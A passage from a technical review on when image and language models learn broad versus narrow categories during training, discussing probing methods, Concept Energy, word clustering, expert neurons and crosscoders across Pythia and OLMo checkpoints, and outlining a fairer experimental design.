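| 18 | 48 | 114 |

This is strong evidence that image classifiers learn broad distinctions before narrow ones, but it does not show when they learn the basic level, because the groups mix levels. The division into 18 groups, for example, put "terrier", a kind of dog, alongside "reptile" and "domestic cat".

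Malashin and colleagues found that two simpler explanations for why networks learn broad classes first didn't fit their results. One is that networks recognize broad classes from blurry outlines, which they may learn before fine detail. The other is that networks recognize them using their lower layers, which settle earlier. Early in training, however, recognizing broad classes depended on fine detail at least as much as recognizing narrow ones did, and the upper layers were better than the lower layers at recognizing both.

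Class similarities in the network's upper layers quickly came to match WordNet distances in the first five epochs. The correlation reached 0.6 around the middle of training and then declined. Training a network only to tell 1,000 classes apart eventually does little to keep related classes close together. Someone who examined only the final checkpoint would underestimate how well the network had once reflected the WordNet hierarchy.

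Next-token prediction differs from this task in several ways. Two photographs of dogs look alike before training begins, but a language model starts with unrelated vectors for "dog" and "poodle". Each photograph also has one correct label, while many words can continue a sentence. Finally, a language model has to predict the word "animal", whereas the image networks learned the broad category only as a by-product of learning narrow ones.

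Malashin and colleagues found a similar effect with text, but it is weaker evidence about how models learn from text. They trained BERT, an older pretrained language model, to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, such as artist, animal and village. Accuracy rose faster on five broader groups of these classes than on random groups. BERT had probably learned a good deal about artists and villages during pretraining, so the experiment shows how quickly it learned to apply its categories, not how it first acquired them.

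### How labels affect the basic level

ImageNet labels a photograph of a dalmatian "dalmatian", never "dog", whereas children hear both words, and "dog" far more often. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) tested how much this difference matters. It compared an image network trained on the 1,000 narrow labels with one trained on 308 basic-level labels for the same images. The basic-level labels came from *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, which had found that learning them first made a network better at the 1,000 narrow classes. Peterson and colleagues also trained two networks on one set of labels first and then on both sets.

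Peterson and colleagues based their main test on an experiment in which people saw a dalmatian with a made-up name, such as "dax", and had to pick out other daxes. People often included other breeds of dog, but did so less often after seeing three dalmatians with the same name. For the networks, the researchers used each picture's similarity to the examples to calculate how likely it was to be a dax.

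The network trained only on narrow labels hardly extended the name to other breeds. All three networks that had learned basic labels extended it much more, as people do. These networks also extended the name less after three dalmatians, but they had not learned to do this. Peterson and colleagues had built the effect of extra examples into the formula.

Training on basic labels alone also led a network to separate natural things from artificial ones, although none of its labels expressed that distinction. The network's similarities between items accounted for 57% of the variation in people's similarity ratings, compared with 38% for the network trained on narrow labels. This figure also depended on the order of training. It was 57% when basic labels came second and 41% when they came first.

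The size of this difference is uncertain because Peterson and colleagues trained the basic-label network from scratch but used a ready-made network for the narrow labels. Earlier work had also achieved a similar match to human ratings with a different network trained only on narrow labels. Peterson and colleagues tested the networks after training had finished, so their results show that labels affect how strongly a network prefers the basic level, but not which level it learns first.

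*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) suggests that the better match to human similarity ratings does not require basic-level labels. Mehta and Bonner trained hundreds of image networks on between 2 and 64 broad classes, which they created by repeatedly dividing the images in half along the main dimensions of variation in an existing network. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched human similarity judgements better than a network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet labels, and fit brain activity in people and monkeys at least as well.

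The classes had to be meaningful, since groups based on raw pixels fit brain activity poorly. Peterson and colleagues' basic labels may therefore have helped because they were broader than the original labels, not because the basic level is special. Mehta and Bonner did not repeat the dax test, so their results do not weaken the evidence that basic labels encourage generalization to the basic level.

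Models trained on captions learn the labels that people choose to write. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) found that Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo preferred basic-level names when describing images. They attribute this preference to the human data the models were trained on. The explanation is plausible, but they did not vary the training data to test it.

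### Invented categories in ordinary text

Most of these experiments gain control by giving up ordinary text. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, tried to keep both control and ordinary text. They took partly trained Pythia and OLMo 2 models and continued training them on the original text, with added sentences about eight invented things. The names and properties were made-up words, as in "bisder gruffles deakly", so they could not have appeared in the models' earlier training.

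The eight things formed a tree in which all eight shared two properties, each group of four shared two more, and each pair shared another two. No sentence named the groups. Sobotka and colleagues also gave one member of one pair an extra property and never mentioned the property in connection with the other member. They gave each of the six things outside that pair an extra property of its own.

The models gave the first extra property a higher probability for the other member of the pair than they gave the properties of the six outsiders. This difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text. Such a test would be nearly impossible with real dog breeds, because no one can remove from a large body of text everything that dalmatians and poodles have in common.

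The models' activations also came to reflect the tree. Activations were most similar for two things in the same pair, less similar for two things that shared only a group of four, and least similar for two things from different groups. In OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, a clustering method recovered the whole tree. The result shows that models can learn a hierarchy from shared properties, but Sobotka and colleagues did not report when each level appeared, so it is unclear which level the models learned first.

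Sobotka and colleagues' test of how a fact spreads could address the order in which models acquire categories, but they averaged the results for all six items outside the pair. Only two of those six belong to the same group of four as the pair. Measuring these two separately from the other four at successive checkpoints would test the linear theory's prediction about how far new facts spread.

Models already trained on more ordinary text generally extended properties within pairs more strongly. Larger models did so less strongly than smaller ones trained on the same invented sentences. Larger Pythia models also memorized the individual facts faster, which may have reduced their need to rely on categories. An order of acquisition found in a small model may therefore not hold in a large one.

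Sobotka and colleagues put the invented facts into every training batch for 5,000 steps, because the models failed to memorize them when they appeared less often. In ordinary training, facts about an uncommon breed of dog are much more scattered. When training continued without the invented facts, the models forgot them and lost the tendency to generalize from them within a few hundred steps.

The tree was also regular, with two properties for each group and no exceptions such as penguins. An experimenter could give the middle level of an invented taxonomy extra properties or more frequent names, varying the two separately to test the linear theory's predictions for each.

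## Probes that read category structure from checkpoints

Other researchers have measured how much category information the activations of ordinary models contain at successive checkpoints, rather than writing their own training data. In Pythia models, very broad noun categories become decodable around step 1,000 or a little earlier. One report did not find broad categories emerging before narrow ones, but its timing appears to come from a model of speech, not text.

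### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe scores each category by multiplying each number in an activation by a weight and adding up the results. The highest-scoring category is the probe's answer. The researcher adjusts the weights using labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. Since the probe can only weigh and add, high accuracy suggests that the model had already separated the categories in a fairly simple way.

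A probe can also succeed by memorizing words. If it learns from one sentence that "dalmatian" is an animal, it can classify "dalmatian" correctly in another, because every word has its own vector. This works to some extent even before the language model's training begins, when the vectors are random.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's score comes from memorizing words. Each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dalmatian" and "hatchback" might both be A while "poodle" is B. A second probe, the control probe, learns these labels from the same activations. Selectivity is the accuracy of the real probe minus that of the control probe. If the real probe scores 85% and the control 70%, selectivity is 15 percentage points.

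The meaning of selectivity depends on whether the test words also appeared in the probe's training examples. If they did, the control probe can score well by memorizing their labels. If every test word is new, the control probe can do no better than chance, so selectivity is accuracy above chance. New words are the better test of a category because the probe has to classify them without having been trained on their labels.

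### Matching distances in WordNet

Instead of sorting words into categories, a structural probe looks for the whole hierarchy at once. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, adapted this method, which other researchers had designed for grammar. The probe is a table of weights *B* that maps each activation to a point in a smaller space. Training adjusts *B* to minimize

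Σ | ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² − *d*ᵢⱼ |

where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the activations for two words and *d*ᵢⱼ is the number of WordNet links between them. The squared distance between two points should therefore equal the number of links.

Squared distances can exactly match the number of links between categories in a tree. Dalmatian is one link from dog, and dog is two links from animal by the shortest route, so dalmatian is three links from animal. If the step from dalmatian to dog is at right angles to the step from dog to animal, Pythagoras's theorem gives a squared distance of 1 + 2 = 3 between dalmatian and animal. This works for any tree if each link has its own direction, but a large tree needs far more directions than a probe normally has.

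Orhan and colleagues used 35,352 WordNet noun meanings, each represented by one word. They left out verbs and adjectives because a probe could have scored well just by distinguishing them from nouns. They put about 20% of each category's members in the test set. They scored the probe by the Spearman correlation between WordNet distances and distances in the probe's space, which is 1 if both rank the word pairs in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

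With 200 dimensions, the probe scored 0.29 on the best layer of Pythia-1.4B and 0.41 on the best layer of the larger Llama 2 13B. Scores also rose with size within the Pythia family. They were highest in the middle layers, so the models seem to build up this structure over several layers instead of just storing it in their word vectors. The same kind of probe reached 0.81 for grammatical structure in Pythia.

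In a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, the WordNet score rose gradually during training. Orhan and colleagues also trained a probe that only had to place directly linked words closer together than other words, because it may not matter exactly how far "dog" is from "river". This probe's results also improved gradually.

Neither curve shows which level came first. The 35,352 nouns form about 625 million pairs, and the 607 words in the mammal part of the hierarchy form only about 184,000 of them, or 0.03%. Whether a model learned to tell dogs from cats would have almost no effect on the overall correlation.

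A two-dimensional version of the probe placed the largest categories well but not the smaller ones or the exact links. Because it was applied to finished models, this result does not show that models learn large categories before small ones. It may also reflect the probe more than the model, because a two-dimensional probe cannot give each link its own direction and reduces its error most by getting the distances between large groups roughly right.

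### The reported absence of a sequence

Orhan and colleagues state that they "did not observe a sequential emergence of semantic categories", although Saxe and colleagues' theory had led them to expect one. To test whether larger categories emerged earlier, they treated a WordNet noun and everything below it as a category. Size did not predict when a category emerged. For example, mammals did not separate into primates, marsupials, rodents and carnivores before carnivores separated into groups such as dogs and felines.

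The appendix figure behind this statement seems to show the timing for Wav2vec 2.0, a model that learns from recorded speech. The caption lists this model for the panel that plots scores against category size, but lists no model for the two timing panels. One of those has an axis that runs to 400 checkpoints, whereas a Pythia run has 154. The other has a time axis labelled up to 10 million tokens, which a Pythia model processes in its first five training steps. Pythia and Llama 2 appear only in the last panel, which shows their scores after training.

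The measure itself could have detected a coarse-to-fine order. For each word, it finds the five words with the most similar activations and assigns it the category most of them belong to. It then computes an F1 score, which is high only if the method finds most members of a category and includes few outsiders. Suppose a model has separated animals from everything else but not sorted them by kind, and a tenth of the animals are dogs. A dalmatian's five neighbours would all be animals, but three or more would be dogs less than 1% of the time. The F1 score would therefore be high for animal and close to zero for dog.

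Speech models are poorly suited to studying this order, however, because words that are close in WordNet, such as "dog" and "hunting dog", can also sound alike. Orhan and colleagues found that models trained on music, environmental sounds or French had WordNet scores in the same range as those trained on English speech, and concluded that most of the score came from sound. Names within a narrow category, such as kinds of dog, probably share sounds more often than names across a broad one, such as "dog" and "salmon". Sound could therefore make narrow categories detectable early and hide a coarse-to-fine order in how models learn meaning.

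Of the 187 categories with more than 100 words, the English-trained speech model identified 167 better than a model trained on environmental sounds did. This advantage may partly reflect knowledge of English word forms, and the comparison does not show when each category emerged.

Like depth in WordNet, the number of words in a category doesn't reliably indicate its level. In the mammal example, "primate", "marsupial" and "carnivore" are broader than "dog", but they are not superordinate categories like "animal" and "furniture". People rarely need them to describe everyday things. The example doesn't show whether a model separates animals from vehicles before it separates dogs from cats.

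If the speech model had learned categories mainly by meaning, the null result would count against a strong version of the linear theory, in which each further level of the tree takes several times as long to learn. It is much weaker evidence against the co-occurrence theory, which predicts a gap of only about 20% between the superordinate and basic levels in a small tree. The timing panel's axis covers four orders of magnitude, so a 20% difference would be almost invisible. For text models, Orhan and colleagues report no timing by category, so their result is not evidence against coarse-to-fine learning or for learning all levels together.

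### When noun supersenses become decodable

The best timing evidence for text models concerns supersenses, the broad classes WordNet uses to group words, such as person, animal and artifact. These are roughly superordinate categories, though some are broader. Artifact, for example, includes both vehicles and furniture.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tested Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B at 19 checkpoints, with steps doubling from 1 to 512 and then roughly doubling from 1,000 to 143,000. They trained probes for 12 tasks, mostly about grammar or word statistics. One task was to identify the supersense of a noun in a sentence, using the 12 supersenses that had enough examples. They measured decodability by selectivity, the difference in average accuracy between three real probes and three control probes trained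 for each layer and checkpoint.

They defined onset as the point where selectivity rose most steeply. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they divided the increase in selectivity by the increase in the logarithm of the training step. They placed the onset at the logarithmic midpoint of the interval with the largest result. If selectivity rose fastest between steps 512 and 1,000, for example, the onset would be √(512 × 1,000), or about step 716.

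Wang, Mallinar and colleagues also wanted to know when training puts pressure on a category. They proposed a measure called Concept Energy, which they calculate in four stages:

1. Train a probe and take the directions in activation space that it uses to separate the classes. Twelve classes give 11 directions.
2. At sampled positions in ordinary text, compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in the activation would change the model's prediction error.
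3. Find the share of the gradients' total squared length that lies along the probe's directions. Divide it by the share expected for the same number of random directions, and take the logarithm to base 2.
4. Do the same for the control probe and subtract its result.

Pythia-410M has 1,024 numbers in each activation, so 11 random directions would capture about 1.1% of the total on average. If the real probe's directions captured 2.2% and the control's 1.1%, Concept Energy would be 1. A positive value means the prediction error is more sensitive to changes along the directions that encode the category than along those that encode arbitrary labels. It does not show that the model uses the category to make predictions.

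For the classification tasks in Pythia-1B, including noun supersenses, Concept Energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000. In Pythia-410M, it peaked between about steps 256 and 1,000 for almost all of these tasks. The effect for noun supersenses was modest. Its median in Pythia-410M from step 64 onward was 0.20, which means the real probe's directions captured about 15% more of the gradients than the control's did.

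The first energy peak usually came before the steepest rise in decodability. For noun supersenses, it came first in 15 of the 16 layers of Pythia-1B and 14 of the 24 layers of Pythia-410M. In the remaining layers the two were too close to separate.

The appendix plots the onset for noun supersenses without giving a step number, but the reported lag can be used to estimate it. Averaged over layers in Pythia-410M, the decodability of noun supersenses rose most steeply at about 1.8 times the step of the first energy peak. If that peak was between steps 256 and 1,000, the steepest rise was roughly between steps 460 and 1,800.

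He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found similar timing in the unembedding vectors, which a model uses to score each possible next token. For each of 35 supersenses, they used a probe to distinguish the vectors of words in that category from all others. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the proportions of members and non-members classified correctly, so guessing scores 50% however small the category is. They counted a category as decodable only once its score was sustained over three checkpoints. All 35 categories became decodable between steps 128 and 1,000 in Pythia-160M, and the median onset in Pythia-1B was step 512.

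Token frequency could produce such a result if, for example, words for people were more common than words for plants. He and colleagues therefore tested how well a probe could do from frequency, word length and other superficial properties alone. They also shuffled the category labels among words with similar properties. Both checks are useful alongside a control task, which tests whether a probe is memorizing but not whether frequency correlates with category.

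The agreement between the two studies makes it fairly likely that very broad noun categories become decodable in Pythia models within roughly the first 1% of training. Neither study measured a basic or subordinate level, so if dogs became distinguishable from cats at step 400, before many of the supersenses became decodable, neither would have detected it.

### Decodable before the model says so

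The unembedding vectors can also keep a model's predictions from reflecting what it already encodes. He et al. gave Pythia-1B the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". At step 1,000, the model ranked "is" above the correct "are". When they kept the final activation from step 1,000 but used the unembedding vectors from the end of training, "are" ranked higher. The early activation already carried useful information about the plural subject, but the unembedding vectors at that step did not yet turn it into the correct prediction.

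They then trained small models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding vectors. With a higher rate, these vectors developed earlier and the model's predictions caught up sooner with what probes could read from its activations. The final prediction error hardly changed. When a model starts to predict "dog" or "animal" correctly may therefore depend partly on a training setting that has little to do with categories.

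Wang, Mallinar and colleagues found a gap of this kind for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M. Decodability rose fastest around step 297, but accuracy on a grammar test rose fastest around step 1,414, almost five times as late. The probe and the grammar test used different sentences, so part of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty. Still, the gap is far larger than the one the co-occurrence theory predicts between category levels, so a study cannot compare two levels if it dates one with a probe and the other with predictions.

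### How the onset rule can decide the order

The order in which two levels are acquired can reverse under a different onset rule, even when the scores are the same. The invented scores below, already corrected for chance, illustrate this.

| Training step | Animals from vehicles | Dogs from cats |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 512 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
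| 4,000 (final) | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The order depends on how onset is defined. If onset is the first checkpoint with a score above 0.25, animals come first, at step 512. If it is the first checkpoint with at least half the final score, the levels tie at step 1,000. If it is the point where the score rises fastest, dogs come first, at about step 716, with animals at about step 1,414. All three definitions are reasonable, but the first shows when some information is available, and the others show when the model learned most of it.

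The Concept Energy results show that this happens with real data. Using the first peak, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues found that energy came before decodability in 11 of the 12 tasks in Pythia-410M. When they instead used the point where half the total energy had accumulated, energy came first in only four tasks and after decodability in three.

Averaging over layers can also produce a misleading date. One of the 12 tasks was to read off a token's frequency. In Pythia-1B, the steepest rise for this task came between steps 32 and 64 in five layers and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight. The average falls between these two periods, when few layers had their steepest rise. If broad categories appeared early in some layers and narrow ones early in others, a single date for each category level would hide that difference.

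### Why scores at different levels are hard to compare

A broad level has few categories and a narrow level has many, so guessing is more successful at the broad level. Suppose a probe scores 60% when choosing between animals and vehicles, and 24% when choosing among 20 basic categories of equal size. The usual correction is

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the broad level this gives (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.2, and for the basic level (0.24 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.2. The two scores are equal after correcting for chance, although judging by the raw scores alone, the model would seem to know far more about the broad level.

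The correction does not make the tasks equally difficult. With 800 labelled words, the probe has 400 examples for each of two superordinate categories, but only 40 for each of 20 basic categories and four for each of 200 subordinate ones. Quinn and Johnson's simulation of infant learning had a similar imbalance, but it affected the network rather than a probe. Selectivity does not solve the problem either, since a control probe can usually memorize random assignments to two labels more easily than to 200.

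*Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) probed the successive rounds in which a diffusion language model generates text by refining a whole passage, not training checkpoints. By the last round, probes identified broad meaning classes 62.3% of the time but the exact token only 15.5% of the time. The token probe had to choose among about 3,400 tokens on average, and a third of the test answers had not appeared in its training examples. The study therefore treats only the ranking as meaningful, not the size of the gap. Even the ranking might change in a fairer comparison between category levels.

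Concept Energy is also noisier when a probe separates fewer classes. A probe for two classes uses one direction and a probe for 12 uses 11, and averaging over more directions reduces noise. In Pythia-410M, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues estimated the random variation at 0.21 for one direction and 0.05 for 15. The value for one direction is about as large as the median effect for noun supersenses. The leading directions of a real probe tend to carry more energy, which would help, but an animal–vehicle test would still be noisier than a test with many classes.

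Word frequency creates a different bias. Suppose that "dog" appears once in 10,000 tokens and "dalmatian" once in 10 million. By step 1,000, a Pythia model has been trained on about 210,000 occurrences of "dog" and about 210 of "dalmatian". If a study tests the basic level with common words and the subordinate level with rare ones, the model may learn the basic level first because it learns frequent words sooner, regardless of how the categories are structured.

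Tokenizers also tend to split rare names into several tokens. A researcher then has to read the category from the last token or from an average over all of them, and an early checkpoint may not yet have learned to combine them. He et al. avoided this by using only single-token words, which is reasonable for supersenses but would leave few dog breeds to test.

### Checkpoints and random seeds

If checkpoints are saved at every doubling and onsets are equally likely anywhere on a logarithmic scale, two onsets 20% apart fall in different intervals only about one time in four. The rest of the time, the two levels appear to emerge together. Even Pythia's full set of checkpoints is spaced this widely between steps 512 and 2,000, when many supersenses seem to become decodable.

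The early gap that Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found in OLMo 3, between steps 0 and 1,000, spans even more text, because each step covers about twice as many tokens as a Pythia step. If OLMo 3 learns supersenses after about as much text as Pythia does, most would already be decodable at its first checkpoint after step 0.

Random seeds may be less of a problem. Van der Wal and colleagues found that probe scores for grammar, names and topics followed much the same course in the ten runs of each model size. The only two clear outliers among the 50 runs were 410-million-parameter models whose prediction error had spiked during training.

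Individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance as the formula above does. Agreement on multiple-choice questions peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then fell to about 0.5. So the average order of category levels may be stable across runs even if the order for a particular chain, such as dalmatian, dog and animal, varies.

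Ten runs are enough to detect a consistent order. If neither category level tended to come first, the same level would lead in all ten runs in about one experiment in 500. One level would lead in at least eight of the ten runs in about one experiment in nine, so a result of eight to two would not be convincing.

### What a fair test would need

No published study appears to have used the same real words to measure when a language model acquires each of the three levels. Wang and colleagues come closest with an invented language that has three nested levels, but its words have no meanings. Suitable real words are available in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), which uses Italian words that people produced as examples of 187 basic-level categories, grouped into 12 superordinate ones. That study tests finished models, not checkpoints.

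The most important choice is to use the same words to probe for superordinate, basic and subordinate labels. Given the activation for "beagle", one probe could classify it as an animal or a vehicle, another as a dog or a cat, and a third as a hound or a terrier. Because all three probes would use the same activation, any difference in when these distinctions appear during training could not come from "beagle" being rarer than "dog" or from how the tokenizer splits it. The frequency of the category names could still matter, since a model may learn about beagles partly from sentences about dogs.

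Each probe should distinguish two categories, with the same number of training examples at every level, and should be tested on words that were not in its training data. An animal–vehicle probe trained on dogs and cars could be tested on fish and boats, to make sure it had not simply learned to recognize dogs. A dog–cat probe should likewise be tested on new breeds.

Subordinate categories are hard to probe because a probe can separate dalmatians from poodles just by telling the two words apart, which it can do even with the random vectors of an untrained model. The subordinate level would then seem to be present from step 0. Hounds and terriers avoid this problem because each group has several members, so a researcher can train the probe on some and test it on others. For dalmatians, a researcher could train the probe on descriptions that do not name the breed, such as "a white dog with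 black spots", and test it on the name. The broader levels would need the same kind of test for a fair comparison.

Control probes should be trained on random groups that match the real categories in size and word frequency. A probe at step 0 would show how much can be decoded before the model has learned anything. The study would also need human judgements to confirm that dog and cat are basic-level categories, and hound and terrier are not, for the people whose usage it takes as its standard.

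Researchers would also need more closely spaced checkpoints than the public releases provide. They could retrain a small Pythia model, since its training text and settings are public, and save it every 20 steps up to step 2,000. The resulting 100 checkpoints would cover the period in which supersenses seem to emerge. Each run would use about 4 billion tokens, less than half of what He and colleagues used for each of their small models, so repeating it with ten seeds should be feasible.

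Finally, the test should be able to find an order when there is one. To check this, researchers could add an invented taxonomy to the training text, as Sobotka and colleagues did, and introduce its levels at different times so that the correct order is known. Sobotka and colleagues made up new words for each of their three seeds and assigned them to the tree afresh, so that the spelling of a few words would not decide the result. If the probes recovered the known order when the levels were 20% apart, finding no order among real words would be good evidence that the model learned the levels together. That finding would be inconclusive if the probes recovered the known order only when the levels were several times further apart.

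## Clusters, neurons and features across checkpoints

A probe finds only the categories its designer has labelled, but other methods start from the model's activations. Researchers sort the activations into clusters, look for neurons that respond to a concept, or break activations down into simpler parts, and then compare the results with human categories. In these studies, category structure appears early in training and then keeps changing. Some also report that models represent single words before groups of related words, which seems to conflict with a coarse-to-fine order.

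### Clusters of words

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether words that people put in the same category also have similar activations. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as chair in furniture and robin in bird, from three psychological studies of the 1970s, two of them by Rosch. They put each word into the sentence "This is a [word]." and recorded the model's activations for the word at every layer. They then used the k-means algorithm, without the human labels, to group items with similar activations into as many clusters as there were human categories.

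They scored the match with adjusted mutual information (AMI). The mutual information *I* is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about its category. The usual adjustment is

AMI = (*I* − *I*₀) / (*H* − *I*₀)

where *I*₀ is the average mutual information for random clusters of the same sizes. *H* is the average entropy of the two groupings, which is roughly the number of bits needed to specify an item's category. A perfect match scores 1 and random clusters score 0 on average.

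AMI does not measure which distinctions the clusters capture. Suppose there are 16 equally large categories, so identifying an item's category takes four bits. A model separates them perfectly into four broad groups of four but does not distinguish the categories within each group. K-means with 16 clusters then splits each group arbitrarily into four. An item's cluster gives two of the four bits, so with enough items the AMI is about 0.5. A model that partly separates all 16 categories could get the same score.

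Shani and colleagues tracked the score over 57 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, from step 1,000 to step 557,000 (about 4 billion to 2.5 trillion tokens). The score rose from near zero to about 0.45 by step 100,000, then improved slowly. During the slower period, the best score moved from layer 29 to layer 23. They interpret this as a shift to a more efficient representation of the same categories.

The paper also states that the model reached 80% of its final alignment within 10% of training, but step 100,000 is 18% of the way to step 557,000. The score of 0.45 at step 100,000 is about 80% of the 0.55 that finished models typically reached, so only the 10% figure is inconsistent with that step. The appendix on training does not explain the difference. The six checkpoints chosen to illustrate the trend do not show when the rapid rise ended, because none falls between steps 1,000 and 101,000. Even the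 full series has gaps of about 45 billion tokens, or more than 20,000 Pythia steps.

The shape of the curve is more reliable than its height. The main text gives an average AMI of about 0.45 for the models' input vectors, before any context is added, but most of the scores for these vectors in an appendix table are below 0.15.

Clustering also detects categories later than probing does. Probes could decode very broad noun categories from Pythia models after about 2 billion tokens, whereas the clusters in OLMo-7B were still near chance after 4 billion. These results come from different models, but the methods also differ in what they can detect. A probe can use a single weak direction that separates animals from artifacts. K-means groups activations by all their differences, so it recovers a category only when the category accounts for much of the variation.

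Most of the 34 categories are superordinate, such as furniture and clothing, although bird is basic-level. Each item has only one label, so the curve does not show which level is learned first. Researchers could partly test this with the same checkpoints by making fewer clusters and scoring them against broader groups, such as living things and artifacts. If the score for these groups rose first, that would support a coarse-to-fine order, at least above the basic level.

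Shani and colleagues also conclude that models capture broad categories but miss finer distinctions. To test this, they compared people's ratings of how typical an item is of its category (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin) with the similarity between a model's vectors for the item and for the category name. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models that predict the next word, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for word2vec.

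These correlations come from fully trained models, so they don't show when models learn fine distinctions. OLMo-7B is also not among the models listed. Typicality is different from category level, since a model could tell robins from penguins without placing either closer to "bird".

### Neurons that respond to a concept

In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) looked for category structure in individual neurons, the units whose outputs make up a layer's activations. They studied Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. For each concept, such as dog, they used 400 sentences that another language model had written about it, along with 1,000 sentences about other concepts.

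They then treated each neuron as a detector and ranked all 1,400 sentences by how strongly the neuron responded. For a good dog detector, the dog sentences would be at the top. They scored the ranking by average precision, which is 1 if every dog sentence comes first and about 0.29 if the order is random. In the main analysis, a neuron scoring above 0.5 counted as an expert for dog.

If a model treats dogs as animals, some of its experts for particular animals should also be experts for "animal". Let *E*(*c*) be the set of experts for concept *c*. Fedzechkina and colleagues took the neurons that were experts for all four of dog, cat, horse and cheetah, and calculated the percentage that were also experts for animal:

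overlap = 100 × |*E*(animal) ∩ *E*(dog) ∩ *E*(cat) ∩ *E*(horse) ∩ *E*(cheetah)| / |*E*(dog) ∩ *E*(cat) ∩ *E*(horse) ∩ *E*(cheetah)|

If 200 neurons are experts for all four and 84 of them are also experts for animal, the overlap is 42%. The instructions for the animal sentences ruled out naming particular kinds of animal, so the overlap should not simply come from mentions of dogs in those sentences.

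The study calls words like "dog" and "cat" sub-ordinate, but in Rosch's terms they are basic-level, so the study covers superordinate and basic categories but no subordinate ones such as "dalmatian". At step 1, the overlap was zero for both animals and vehicles in all three models.

| Model and category | Step 512 | Step 4,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B, animal | 0% | 63% | 42% |
| 12B, vehicle | 0% | 80% | 74% |
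| 1B, animal | 0% | 84% | 61% |
| 1B, vehicle | 0% | 83% | 84% |
| 70M, animal | Not reported | 0% | 100% |
| 70M, vehicle | 0% | 75% | 100% |

When Fedzechkina and colleagues paired superordinate words with the wrong narrower words, the overlap in the finished 12B model was always below 15%. The structure is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, at least in the two larger models. The smallest model has far fewer experts, so its figures may come from only a handful of neurons.

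The hierarchy seems to settle by about step 4,000, but it could have appeared earlier, because the tables include no checkpoints between steps 512 and 4,000, a gap of about 7 billion tokens. The timing also varies by category. In the 1B model at step 512, the overlap was still zero for animals and vehicles but already 37% for school subjects and 33% for organs of the body. If a study took its superordinate and basic categories from different subject areas, differences between the areas could therefore hide a difference between the levels.

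The measure cannot show which level came first, because it depends on both levels. The overlap is zero if neurons respond to all four animals but not to the word "animal". If no neuron responds to all four, the denominator is zero, and an overlap of zero would not mean that the model lacks the broad category. To compare onset times, researchers would need to track the experts for each level separately.

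The study's animals are dogs, cats, horses and cheetahs, which are all four-legged mammals, so a neuron that responds to all of them may represent mammals rather than animals. This might explain why the overlap for animals fell between step 4,000 and the end of training in both larger models. If the 12B model gained neurons for fur or hooves, for example, the mammals could share more experts with each other without sharing more with "animal". The study does not test this explanation.

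Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the sets of expert neurons changed a great deal between the checkpoints tested before step 36,000. They also found that, at every checkpoint after step 1, words that shared more experts tended to be words that people judged more similar, and that the hierarchy was already present at step 4,000. These later findings do not fit their suggestion that the expert sets changed early on because the model had not yet acquired semantic knowledge.

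The two findings are compatible if the relations between words stabilize before the neurons that represent them do. Suppose 100 neurons respond to all four animals at step 4,000, and 63 of them also respond to "animal". By step 36,000, a different 100 neurons could respond to all four animals, again with 63 that also respond to "animal". The overlap would be the same even though no neuron had kept its role. In that case, the early hierarchy is good evidence that the model relates dogs to animals, but a neuron identified at step 4,000 may represent something else later.

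### Features and how researchers follow them

Single neurons are awkward units because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder looks for cleaner ones. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation *x* from a long list of directions:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each direction *d* belongs to a feature, and *f* is how strongly the feature is active. The list may contain tens of thousands of features, but the autoencoder must represent each activation with only a few of them. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages in which it is most active.

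Autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints number their features independently, so feature 500 in one does not correspond to feature 500 in the other. A crosscoder solves this by using the same feature strengths *f* for every checkpoint and giving each checkpoint its own directions *d*. If a feature is not needed at some checkpoint, training shrinks its direction there to almost zero length. The length of the direction therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

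In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features existed in the untrained models and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at very different times. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was 0.31 in a sample of 100, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

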